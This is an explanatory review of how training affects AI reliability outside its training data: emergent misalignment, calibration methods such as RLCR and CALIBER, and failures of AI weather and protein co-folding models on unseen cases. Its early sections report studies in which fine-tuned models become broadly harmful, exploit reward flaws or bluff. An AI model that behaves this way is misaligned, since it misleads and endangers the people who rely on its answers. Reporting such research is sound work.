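Training can also change a model's answers on subjects that have no obvious connection to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security vulnerabilities and found that the models also behaved badly when given requests unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means conflicting with what the developers intended, for example by encouraging harm.

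*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extends the result to fine-tuning on incorrect responses in any of several narrow domains, which could also cause emergent misalignment. Reinforcement learning on a reasoning model could cause it too, and it occurred even in models without safety training. The paper attributes the effect to internal features that correspond to a kind of character, such as a "toxic persona". Strengthening these features made a model more misaligned, and suppressing them made it less so. On this account, the model predicts the fine-tuning data more easily by taking on the character of a malicious or careless writer, and it keeps that character on other tasks.

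*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) cites two studies in which models that learned to exploit flaws in a reward became broadly misaligned. Learning to bluff may have a similar effect, but Bottman and Oblomkov tested for bluffing only on the tasks used in training, so it is unknown whether their collapsed models would also have been less honest about other things. The persona paper also cites a more hopeful result, that fine-tuning on true statements improved accuracy on new questions.

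This research is of limited use to the metallurgist because it mostly measures a model's character rather than its accuracy. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes the usual test. The model receives eight open-ended questions in two formats, and GPT-4o rates each response for alignment and coherence. One of the questions is how to make a quick buck. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice will answer it with risky financial advice, so the paper adds a check that removes responses within the training subject. These tests don't show how often a model with emergent misalignment would be wrong about an alloy. A model that gives harmful advice may well be wrong more often, but finding out requires a separate test with known answers.

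### How robust the effect is

Several later experiments reproduce emergent misalignment but find that its size depends on seemingly minor details. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly trained models towards misaligned behaviour and back. Both changes were highly sensitive to superficial properties of the datasets. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* had reported that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can reverse the effect, but Rao and colleagues found that rapid reversals largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length. Some reported reversals may still be real, but a developer who sees one should compare responses of similar length before concluding that the model is fixed.

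The format of the data also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) starts by noting that datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice cause more misalignment than insecure code does. In all three advice datasets, people ask for advice, but in the code dataset they don't. Changing the format of the prompts but not their content altered how much misalignment the training caused. The paper also compares the internal directions that training on each dataset adds to an OLMo model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.77 between medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. If every dataset activated the same bad character, these directions should be similar too. At least in that model, similar behaviour seems to have different internal causes.

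Whether narrow training has any effect can depend on the base model. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, training on insecure code produced emergent misalignment only in the versions specialised for programming.

Even for a single model, the measured rate of misalignment is uncertain. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that it depends on the few questions in the test, the model that judges the responses and the thresholds for counting a response as misaligned. A loss of ability can also be counted as misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately in eight open models, before and after fine-tuning, using 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates often behaved badly in different ways. For instance, two models might both score 20%, one for giving false information and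 the other for being hostile, but only the false information would matter much to someone who wants a technical answer.

### Old names for birds

The side effects need not involve anything harmful. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions about birds with archaic species names from the nineteenth century. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then behaved in many other contexts as if it belonged to that century. Researchers call this weird generalisation. The bird data isn't false in the way bad medical advice is, but a model that answers from a nineteenth-century point of view will be wrong about much of modern technology, such as stainless steel, which metallurgists developed in the 1910s.

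This effect also varies greatly between models. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found it much weaker in an open model and found no significant effect in Qwen3-8B. Its own experiment on bird names likewise found only a small effect when every training example used an archaic name. But mixing in ordinary examples can strengthen the effect, as it did in the bird experiment when prompts with archaic answers began with the name Michael and ordinary ones began with James or Alice. Diluting a doubtful source of training data with good data therefore does not always make it safer, though a developer might reasonably expect it to.

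*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tests how far such effects carry from one model to another. Its researchers searched for narrow datasets that changed unrelated behaviour in Qwen3-1.7B, then fine-tuned five other models on each dataset. In 72% of cases, the side effect appeared in all five. The bar was fairly low, since the behaviour only had to become significantly more common than before. All the models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

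The datasets came from a deliberate search, so the 72% doesn't measure how likely an ordinary dataset is to have a hidden side effect. The researchers also asked auditors to pick each dataset's side effect from several options. When the auditors chose correctly, the effect carried over to all five models 84% of the time. When none of them did, it carried over 53% of the time. So the effects that are hardest to foresee are also less consistent across models. A developer who looks for them in a small model before training a larger one will miss some and find others that the larger model doesn't have.

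## Trials of training methods meant to keep confidence accurate

Rewarding a model only for correctness can teach it to guess, so researchers have also tried rewarding accurate confidence. Song and colleagues added unanswerable problems to training, and Bottman and Oblomkov adjusted the payoffs. Both changes affect whether a model makes a claim at all, while the methods below attach a probability to each answer. The metallurgist needs to know whether calibration learned in one subject carries over to another.

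Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared many methods of estimating a classifier's uncertainty and found that calibration got worse as the test data moved further from the training data. One common method, temperature scaling, divides a trained model's raw scores by a single number chosen to make its confidence accurate on held-back examples, but that number may not work for other data. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, cite the 2019 comparison as evidence that such corrections, made after training, do poorly when the data changes. Later researchers, working with language models, have often made calibration part of training. Their methods greatly reduce calibration error on unfamiliar question sets, but in nearly every trial the error remains larger there than on the training subject.

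### A reward for truthful confidence

RLVR gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change this by having the model state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, after its reasoning and answer. With c = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a method from Damani and colleagues, subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward for correctness. A right answer given at 60% confidence receives a reward of 0.84, and a wrong one at the same confidence receives −0.36.

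Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so

expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the answer's chance of being right, p. That maximum is p², so the reward also favors giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence yields 0.36 on average, and claiming certainty yields 0.20.

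The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, report 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reported accurately, would lose 0.24 on average. Adding the correctness reward makes the second answer score higher.

A different penalty might give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. The logarithmic score also favours honest confidence in any given answer. Its penalty is −ln q when the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) when it is wrong, where q is the model's stated confidence. But an honest 50% answer then has an average penalty of 0.69, which outweighs its average reward of 0.5 for correctness. The model would do better to write nonsense and report 0%, and the same is true whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being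 right. Damani and colleagues prove that a reward like theirs works with any score that favours honest confidence and has bounded penalties. The logarithmic score's penalties are unbounded.

The proof identifies the best policy on questions where the model receives this reward. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model learns that policy and whether it applies it to other subjects.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They then tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, mathematics and graduate-level science. Each cell of the table gives the HotpotQA figure first, then the average for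 the other six sets.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |

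RLCR caused almost no loss of accuracy, and its calibration on HotpotQA was excellent, with an average gap of 3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. On the other datasets, the gap rose to 21 points, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, barely changed. At least in this trial, the model's confidence scores still indicated which answers were more doubtful, but they were too far off to take literally as percentages.

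The RLVR model is a weak baseline. Its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate (37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere), and its AUROC is 0.50, as would be expected if it gave nearly 100% confidence for every answer. Its training never rewarded it for stating a confidence, and Damani and colleagues asked for one only in the test. The separate classifier, a second model trained on labelled examples to judge whether the first model's answers were right, is a fairer comparison. On the unfamiliar sets its ECE was 0.24, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21, so RLCR's clearer advantage there is in identifying errors.

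Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may generalise better because the model reasons about its uncertainty in words, because it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve during training, or because a single network produces both the answers and the confidence estimates. They didn't test these explanations separately.

Another experiment trained models on 15,000 mathematics problems, where RLCR lowered the ECE on mathematics to 0.10, from 0.26 with RLVR. On other subjects, RLCR kept its accuracy and was at least as well calibrated as the alternatives. One variant was first trained to imitate 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. It had the best calibration on the other subjects, but its accuracy there fell sharply, perhaps because the imitation stage made it lose some of its earlier knowledge.

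### Confidence before and after reasoning

In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues have a model state its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers, and they train each number towards a different target. If the model samples eight answers to a question and two are right, the target for the first number is 0.25 in all eight responses. The target for the second is 1 in the two right responses and 0 in the other six. Training penalises the squared difference between each number and its target, and also rewards correctness and format.

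The first number was hard to train because this kind of reinforcement learning compares responses to the same question, and those responses all have the same target for that number. The comparison therefore gave the model little to learn from, and its early estimates collapsed to a handful of values. Finlay and colleagues solved this by training only the first number for the first 400 of 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 of 500 in a 30-billion-parameter one.

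Finlay and colleagues trained both models on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They tested them on held-out problems from the same source and on GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). They also reran RLVR and RLCR under the same conditions. In each cell, the first figure is for the smaller model and the second is for the larger.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
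| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 78.9% / 83.3% | 0.211 / 0.162 | 0.210 / 0.166 | 0.502 / 0.528 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 78.6% / 82.6% | 0.092 / 0.029 | 0.142 / 0.110 | 0.753 / 0.807 |
| Mathematics | CALIBER | 78.0% / 81.7% | 0.028 / 0.022 | 0.130 / 0.115 | 0.806 / 0.797 |
| GPQA | RLVR | 38.6% / 59.9% | 0.609 / 0.400 | 0.609 / 0.399 | 0.503 / 0.503 |
| GPQA | RLCR | 38.7% / 42.8% | 0.149 / 0.130 | 0.265 / 0.260 | 0.601 / 0.618 |
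| GPQA | CALIBER | 38.2% / 58.0% | 0.093 / 0.025 | 0.246 / 0.205 | 0.585 / 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | RLVR | 64.5% / 57.4% | 0.317 / 0.418 | 0.303 / 0.418 | 0.674 / 0.509 |
| TriviaQA | RLCR | 63.6% / 56.2% | 0.161 / 0.144 | 0.198 / 0.197 | 0.814 / 0.808 |
| TriviaQA | CALIBER | 63.0% / 57.0% | 0.082 / 0.111 | 0.173 / 0.170 | 0.809 / 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | RLVR | 4.9% / 5.1% | 0.789 / 0.942 | 0.687 / 0.936 | 0.627 / 0.506 |
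| SimpleQA | RLCR | 4.9% / 4.9% | 0.546 / 0.437 | 0.399 / 0.268 | 0.655 / 0.670 |
| SimpleQA | CALIBER | 5.0% / 4.9% | 0.296 / 0.399 | 0.163 / 0.214 | 0.669 / 0.673 |

The larger CALIBER model learned calibration only from mathematics, but its expected calibration error (ECE) on GPQA's graduate science questions was 0.025, nearly as low as on mathematics. This is the most encouraging result in these trials for people who use models outside their training data. GPQA is small, however, so the figure is uncertain, and the true gap between science and mathematics could easily be larger.

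The same training still left models badly overconfident on SimpleQA. Both CALIBER models were right about one time in 20, but their calibration errors are consistent with an average confidence of roughly 35% in the smaller model and 45% in the larger. This is far better than RLVR, whose larger model was apparently almost certain of everything, but the CALIBER models' confidence would still mislead anyone who took it at face value.

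A model that always reports its own average accuracy a as its confidence gets a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is a useful baseline. On TriviaQA the baseline is about 0.24, and both CALIBER models do much better. On GPQA the smaller model scores 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would get by always reporting 38%. On SimpleQA a constant report would score 0.05, much better than CALIBER's 0.163 and 0.214. A user with a new subject can't use a constant report, because it requires knowing the model's accuracy on that subject.

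The larger model scored 42.8% on GPQA after RLCR, compared with 54.0% before reinforcement learning and 59.9% after RLVR. This low score is unexplained, and RLCR led to hardly any loss of accuracy on the other tests. Finlay and colleagues report one checkpoint per method, so the result may be specific to that run.

They also trained a version with the two targets swapped. In the smaller model, the swapped version was slightly better calibrated on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028 for the original. It was worse on the other three sets, including SimpleQA, where its ECE was 0.529 against 0.296. A developer who chose between the two by calibration on mathematics, the training subject, would have picked the one that generalised less well.

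### Calibration against picking out errors

The method with the lowest ECE is often not the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues included simplified versions of three other methods. In one of them, the model states its confidence only before reasoning. This method had an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics in the larger model, almost identical to CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance, because the model had learned to report roughly its average accuracy on every problem.

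Another method asks for confidence after the answer but trains it towards the share of sampled answers that were right. For the smaller model on TriviaQA, it was better than CALIBER at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUROC of 0.840 against 0.809), but its confidence percentages were less accurate (ECE of 0.121 against 0.082). Which method is preferable depends on the use. A metallurgist choosing which 20 of 100 proposed alloys to test mainly needs a good ranking, but deciding whether a single alloy is safe enough to use requires an accurate percentage.

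Even an estimator with a high AUROC may be unable to tell right from wrong answers to the same question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* simulates an estimator that reports each question's exact chance of a right answer without looking at the answer, on questions that vary evenly in difficulty. Its ECE is 0.01 and its AUROC 0.83, yet it gives contradictory answers to the same question the same confidence. In the paper's experiments with 11 language models, scores from common confidence methods mostly stayed stable when the wording changed, as they should, but often failed to change when the meaning of the answer did.

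With CALIBER, confidence responds only slightly to whether the answer is right. Outside mathematics, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points between the first and second estimates when its answer was right, and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong. Most of its confidence therefore seems to come from the question. That is useful for deciding which alloys to send to a laboratory, but much less useful for choosing between two incompatible answers about one alloy. Damani and colleagues, however, report that RLCR reduced how often models were highly confident in contradictory answers.

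### Agreement between sampled answers

Retraining a model isn't always possible, but some methods estimate confidence without changing the answers. The simplest is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. This requires no answer key, but it takes a lot of computation. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) presents a method that reduces the computation by learning in advance to predict agreement from a single response.

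The method samples two responses to each of a set of reference questions without answers and records only whether the two agree. One such record is almost useless, but records from hundreds of questions can be used to fit a curve that converts a score for a response, such as the probability the model gave to its words, into the chance that a second response would agree. A stronger version first learns a better score from the model's internal values. Once the curve is fitted, either version needs only one response to each new question.

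Zollo and colleagues prove that, as the number of reference questions grows, the error in predicting agreement goes to zero. The guarantee covers agreement and not correctness. If C is the confidence, S the rate of agreement and Z the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), then at any level of confidence

|average Z − C| ≤ |average S − C| + |average Z − average S|

The method controls the first term on the right. The second term is the gap between how often the model agrees with itself and how often it is right, and sampling cannot reveal it. If a model calls an unstable alloy stable in 95 of 100 responses, the method will correctly predict 95% agreement, even though those 95 responses are wrong.

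The guarantee also requires new questions to come from the same source as the reference questions, as in conformal prediction. Zollo and colleagues broke this condition by fitting the curve on one mathematics or question-answering set and testing it on another. The figures are ECE values, averaged over up to nine models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

| Method | Maths, same set | Maths, other set | Q&A, same set | Q&A, other set |
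| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Agreement predicted from token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Agreement predicted from internal values | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 responses | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

Changing the reference set doesn't affect raw token probabilities, which involve no fitting, but it does make the learned methods less accurate. Moving between two mathematics sets roughly doubled the stronger version's error and removed nearly all of its lead over token probabilities. The simpler version became worse than the token probabilities it started from. On question answering, both versions kept a substantial lead over token probabilities. The stronger version also did well when the language of the mathematics problems changed, with an ECE of 0.076 against 0.135 for token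 probabilities.

Counting agreement among 100 fresh responses avoids the problem because it uses the new question instead of a reference set. For a metallurgist with a few important questions, the extra computation may be worthwhile. But the method can be badly overconfident when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Olmo-3-7B, an open model, was right only 2% of the time on the paper's version of SimpleQA. Sampling 20 responses instead of five improved the Brier score of its agreement rate from 0.161 to 0.114, while a method that had learned from SimpleQA questions with known answers scored 0.013.

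### Probes on internal values

That better method was a linear probe, like the one Bottman and Oblomkov applied to their collapsed models. Yang and colleagues train it to take the network's internal values after it has processed a question and predict how likely the model is to answer correctly. They measure the true chance as the share of 100 sampled answers that are correct, and their Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probe's prediction and this share. Using a probe takes less computation than producing one word of an answer.

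The table shows results for the open model Qwen3-8B. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems. The last row shows the average score that random confidence values, spread evenly between 0 and 1, would get.

| Probe trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.116 | 0.059 | 0.241 | 0.127 | 0.137 |
| SimpleQA | 0.426 | 0.031 | 0.437 | 0.223 | 0.162 |
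| GSM8K | 0.216 | 0.518 | 0.038 | 0.068 | 0.160 |
| MATH | 0.324 | 0.857 | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.238 |
| Random confidence | 0.287 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.278 | 0.211 |

Probes trained on one mathematics set work well on others, but the probe trained on MATH does far worse than random numbers on SimpleQA. The model answers only 3% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so the probe's score of 0.857 means it predicted near-certain success on most of them. The MATH probe also did worse than random numbers on SimpleQA in the other two models tested.

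Yang and colleagues conclude that probes generalise reasonably well within a domain but not consistently across domains. The SimpleQA row suggests that a change of domain may not be the main cause of the failures. SimpleQA and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, yet the probe trained on SimpleQA did worse than random on TriviaQA in all three models. SimpleQA is much harder than TriviaQA, on which Qwen3-8B answered 60% of questions correctly. A probe trained on questions the model almost always gets wrong probably learns to predict failure, and one trained on questions it almost always gets right probably learns to predict success. If so, a probe is most dangerous on a subject where the model is much weaker than it was on the training questions, because the metallurgist needs a warning there and the probe may not give one.

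Training a probe on TriviaQA and GSM8K together made it accurate on both and usually on similar datasets. On GPQA and on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the combined training helped one model, hurt another and had mixed results for the third. Training on more subjects therefore helps with those subjects and similar ones, but may not help with others.

### Holding on to early uncertainty

Xie and colleagues observed that fine-tuning often damages calibration late in training. In their experiments, expected calibration error (ECE) reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. The training data label one option as right and the others as wrong, so continued training pushes the model towards certainty even on questions where doubt is reasonable.

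Early Uncertainty Anchored Calibration saves a copy of the model from the point in training when it was best calibrated on a validation set. Training then starts again with two added penalties. One grows as the model's probabilities depart from those of the saved copy. The other uses the average of the copy's internal representations for each class, and discourages high confidence on training examples that are not clearly closest to one average.

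Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, and tested it on three other multiple-choice sets. ARC-Challenge has harder school science questions, SciQ also covers science, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

| Test | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, early anchoring | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, anchored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
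| ARC-Easy (training subject) | 6.5% | 1.7% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| SciQ | 6.7% | 2.5% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.3% | 9.3% | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.4% | 12.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% |

Early anchoring cut the error by about half or more in every row, but it lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by about two points. The error still grew as the tests became harder and less familiar, from under 2 points to more than 12.

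Xie and colleagues also trained directly on ARC-Challenge, which helps to separate ordinary overconfidence from the effect of changing the question set. With ordinary fine-tuning, ECE on ARC-Challenge was 17.2% after this direct training and 18.3% after training on ARC-Easy, so the change of question set can't explain most of the error. With early anchoring, the figures were 3.6% and 9.3%. The method had removed most of the ordinary overconfidence, and the change of question set accounted for more than half of the remaining 9.3%.

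### How new the test questions are

Nearly all of these tests move a model from one established question set to another. The answers are already known, which makes it possible to calculate an ECE but limits how new the questions can be. The base models' pretraining data probably covered trivia, school science and arithmetic, so the questions are out-of-distribution only relative to the last stage of training. A model may therefore do well by relying on an existing ability to estimate whether its answers are correct. Those estimates might be wrong for a five-metal alloy nobody has made, because the question would use familiar thermodynamic vocabulary even though the answer was new.

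The trials also used short answers that a program can match, such as a number, a name or an option letter. None tested confidence in a long argument, such as a ten-page case for an alloy's stability, which the metallurgist may want to know is sound. The language models in the tests of transfer between question sets also had at most 30 billion parameters. CALIBER's results on GPQA differed greatly between its two model sizes, so it is risky to predict whether larger models would do better or worse.

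GPQA is the closest of the tests to the metallurgist's question in subject, and SimpleQA may be the closest in another respect, because the model was far less accurate on it than in training. If the model is also much less accurate on new alloys than on competition mathematics, it is probably overconfident about them, possibly by 30 points or more. The metallurgist could detect an error of that size by measuring 100 alloys, which would be enough to estimate the model's accuracy to within about 10 points, and comparing the result with the confidence the model had stated beforehand.

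## Field tests of specialist scientific and medical models

Weather forecasters, drug designers and materials scientists can check their specialist models' answers against observations and experiments. Much of the training data is public, so researchers can often work out how much a new case differs from the training examples. The models fail badly on some unfamiliar cases and do well on others, often depending on whether the training data contained something that works the same way.

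### Storms removed from the training data

FourCastNet is an AI weather model that uses the current state of the global atmosphere to predict its state six hours later, then repeats the step on its own output. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained it on altered versions of the 1979–2015 data to test whether it could forecast tropical cyclones stronger than any in its training data.

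Sun and colleagues trained 25 networks, five on the full data and five on each of four reduced sets. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. The first reduced set left out every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. The second, a control, left out a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong storms. The other two left out the strong storms of only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

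The test used 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, with pressures below 970 hectopascals in ERA5. Networks trained on the full data or the control set predicted these storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The networks trained without any strong storms predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken.

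Ordinary tests would not have revealed this problem, because the same networks were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong ones. An emergency planner would have received a forecast of a moderate storm, with no sign that it was unreliable.

The networks trained without the strong storms of only one ocean did much better there. They predicted that every tested storm in that ocean would intensify, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. They had apparently learned from strong cyclones in other oceans, which develop by the same process. Storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressure, and every training set included them, but they didn't help the networks predict strong tropical cyclones. Contrasts between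 warm and cold air drive those storms, while tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts respected a balance of forces that holds in real cyclones:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed around it, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. ERA5 satisfies this equation, but the forecasts did not within about 200 km of the centre. The networks trained on the full data did no better than those trained without strong storms. Like the transformer that predicted orbits without learning gravity, FourCastNet could forecast strong storms without reproducing the physics behind them. Building this equation into the training might therefore not have helped with the unseen storms.

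### Record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested newer models on a much larger set of unprecedented events. They counted a record wherever the temperature or wind went beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, although a single heatwave can set records at many neighbouring points.

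Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at nearly every forecast length, and the AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the previous record was broken. The researchers concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

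Two later papers dispute this conclusion: Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*. They point out that minimising squared error, a common way to train models that give a single forecast, teaches a model to predict an average. If X is the coming temperature, with mean μ given everything known today, then a forecast a has an expected squared error of

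E[(X − a)²] = Var(X) + (μ − a)²

The best forecast by this measure is a = μ, the average of the possible outcomes. GraphCast was trained on this measure. Pangu-Weather and Fuxi minimised absolute error, which favours the median, but in a symmetric distribution the median and the average are the same. Suppose the possible temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. The ideal forecast is 38°C, yet the temperature will exceed the record 16% of the time. When it does, the forecast is more than 2°C too low, and if it exceeds the record by 2°C, the forecast is 4°C too low. So errors that grow with the margin don't prove that a model can't extrapolate. HRES is more likely to reach an extreme because it simulates one possible future instead of an average.

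Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and also selected cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record. HRES still did better. This test avoids the bias that comes from selecting events by their outcome, but it still compares an average with a single simulation.

Ensembles allow a fairer comparison. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same moment, and the share of them above a threshold serves as the probability of exceeding it. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat records in 2022. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction. The last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

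| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast | Observed records ÷ forecast records | Brier score improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 | (baseline) |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen (based on GenCast) | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The physics-based ensemble predicted too few records, and its corrected version predicted too many. Both AI ensembles predicted close to the right number, so their probabilities for these events were reliable as well as more informative.

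Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on records set in 2022, using thresholds further and further beyond the record. The AI ensembles beat the physics-based one on heat and cold in almost every comparison. Their lead grew with the distance beyond the record for heat, but for wind it shrank with that distance and with the length of the forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that the ranking of single-forecast models can reverse when the forecasts are checked against a different dataset. This may help explain why they found, using mainly ERA5, that the physics-based ensemble predicts the most extreme heat records too often, while Wessel and colleagues, using the European Centre's operational analyses, found that it predicts heat records too rarely.

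These results are compatible with those from the cyclone experiment. When London first reached 40°C, in July 2022, the training data already contained many hotter days elsewhere. A local record is therefore more like a strong storm in a new ocean than a storm stronger than any in the data. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar case, the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024. GraphCast predicted it well, possibly because comparable events had occurred in other regions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* is based on this idea. Neither of the papers on AI ensembles removed extremes from the training data, so they don't show whether an ensemble could forecast a storm stronger than any it had learned from.

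AI models have had mixed results in recent tests on cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted a storm's location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones from 2025. But FGN tended to underestimate peak winds, which the physics-based ensemble predicted more accurately. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that suddenly changed direction.

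More relevant data may solve the problem with wind strength. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as ordinary weather data. Its developers report that it forecasts intensity better than specialised physics-based models do.

### Drugs placed in pockets that no longer fit

Many drugs work by binding to a pocket in a protein. Co-folding models predict the protein's shape together with the position of the drug or other small molecule (the ligand). They start from the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure, and they learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. On a common benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (one is roughly the width of an atom) of their true position.

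Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered binding pockets so that the ligand should no longer fit. In CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, they made three versions by replacing the 11 amino acids closest to the ligand. The first version replaced all 11 with glycine, which has almost no side chain to hold a ligand. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket. The third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

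All four models that Masters and colleagues tested still placed ATP in the glycine version of CDK2 much as before. With phenylalanine, two models partly moved the ATP, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside the pocket. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so they repeated the test on a protein and inhibitor that weren't. Three of the four models put the inhibitor in almost the same place after every alteration.

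Masters and colleagues also ran physical simulations to check which alterations to the protein should have prevented binding. ATP was in the pocket 61% of the time with the original protein, 42% with the glycine version and 0% with the other two. The glycine result is therefore weaker evidence of model error, since ATP may still bind to that version. Predicting binding for the other two versions is a clear error.

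They then applied the alterations to 285 protein–ligand complexes and used AlphaFold 3 to predict the structures. Before any alteration, 78% of predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100 had the ligand in its true position. Afterwards, between 42% and 52% still had it there, and this share was largely independent of confidence. A drug designer who kept only high-confidence predictions would still accept many that are probably impossible.

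One likely reason is that these models look up related proteins as part of their input. A protein with 11 altered amino acids still has the same relatives, so much of the input doesn't change.

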